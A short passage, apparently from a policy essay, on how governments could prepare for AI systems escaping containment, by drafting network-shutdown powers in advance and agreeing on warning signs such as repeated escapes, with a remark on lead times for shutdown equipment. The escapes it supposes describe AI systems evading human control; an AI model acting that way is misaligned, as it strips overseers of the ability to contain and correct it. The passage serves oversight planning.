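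A government can plan the most dangerous measures without putting them in place. Lawyers can draft a power to shut down national networks, and engineers can study what a shutdown would break, without anyone having that power yet. The government could then agree on signs that would justify going further, such as several escapes that ordinary containment failed to stop. Mengesha and colleagues recommend reviewing plans whenever such signs appear, but do not say what the signs should be. The signs would have to appear early enough to leave time to act. A warning six months before the emergency would be too late if shutdown equipment takes two years to install.
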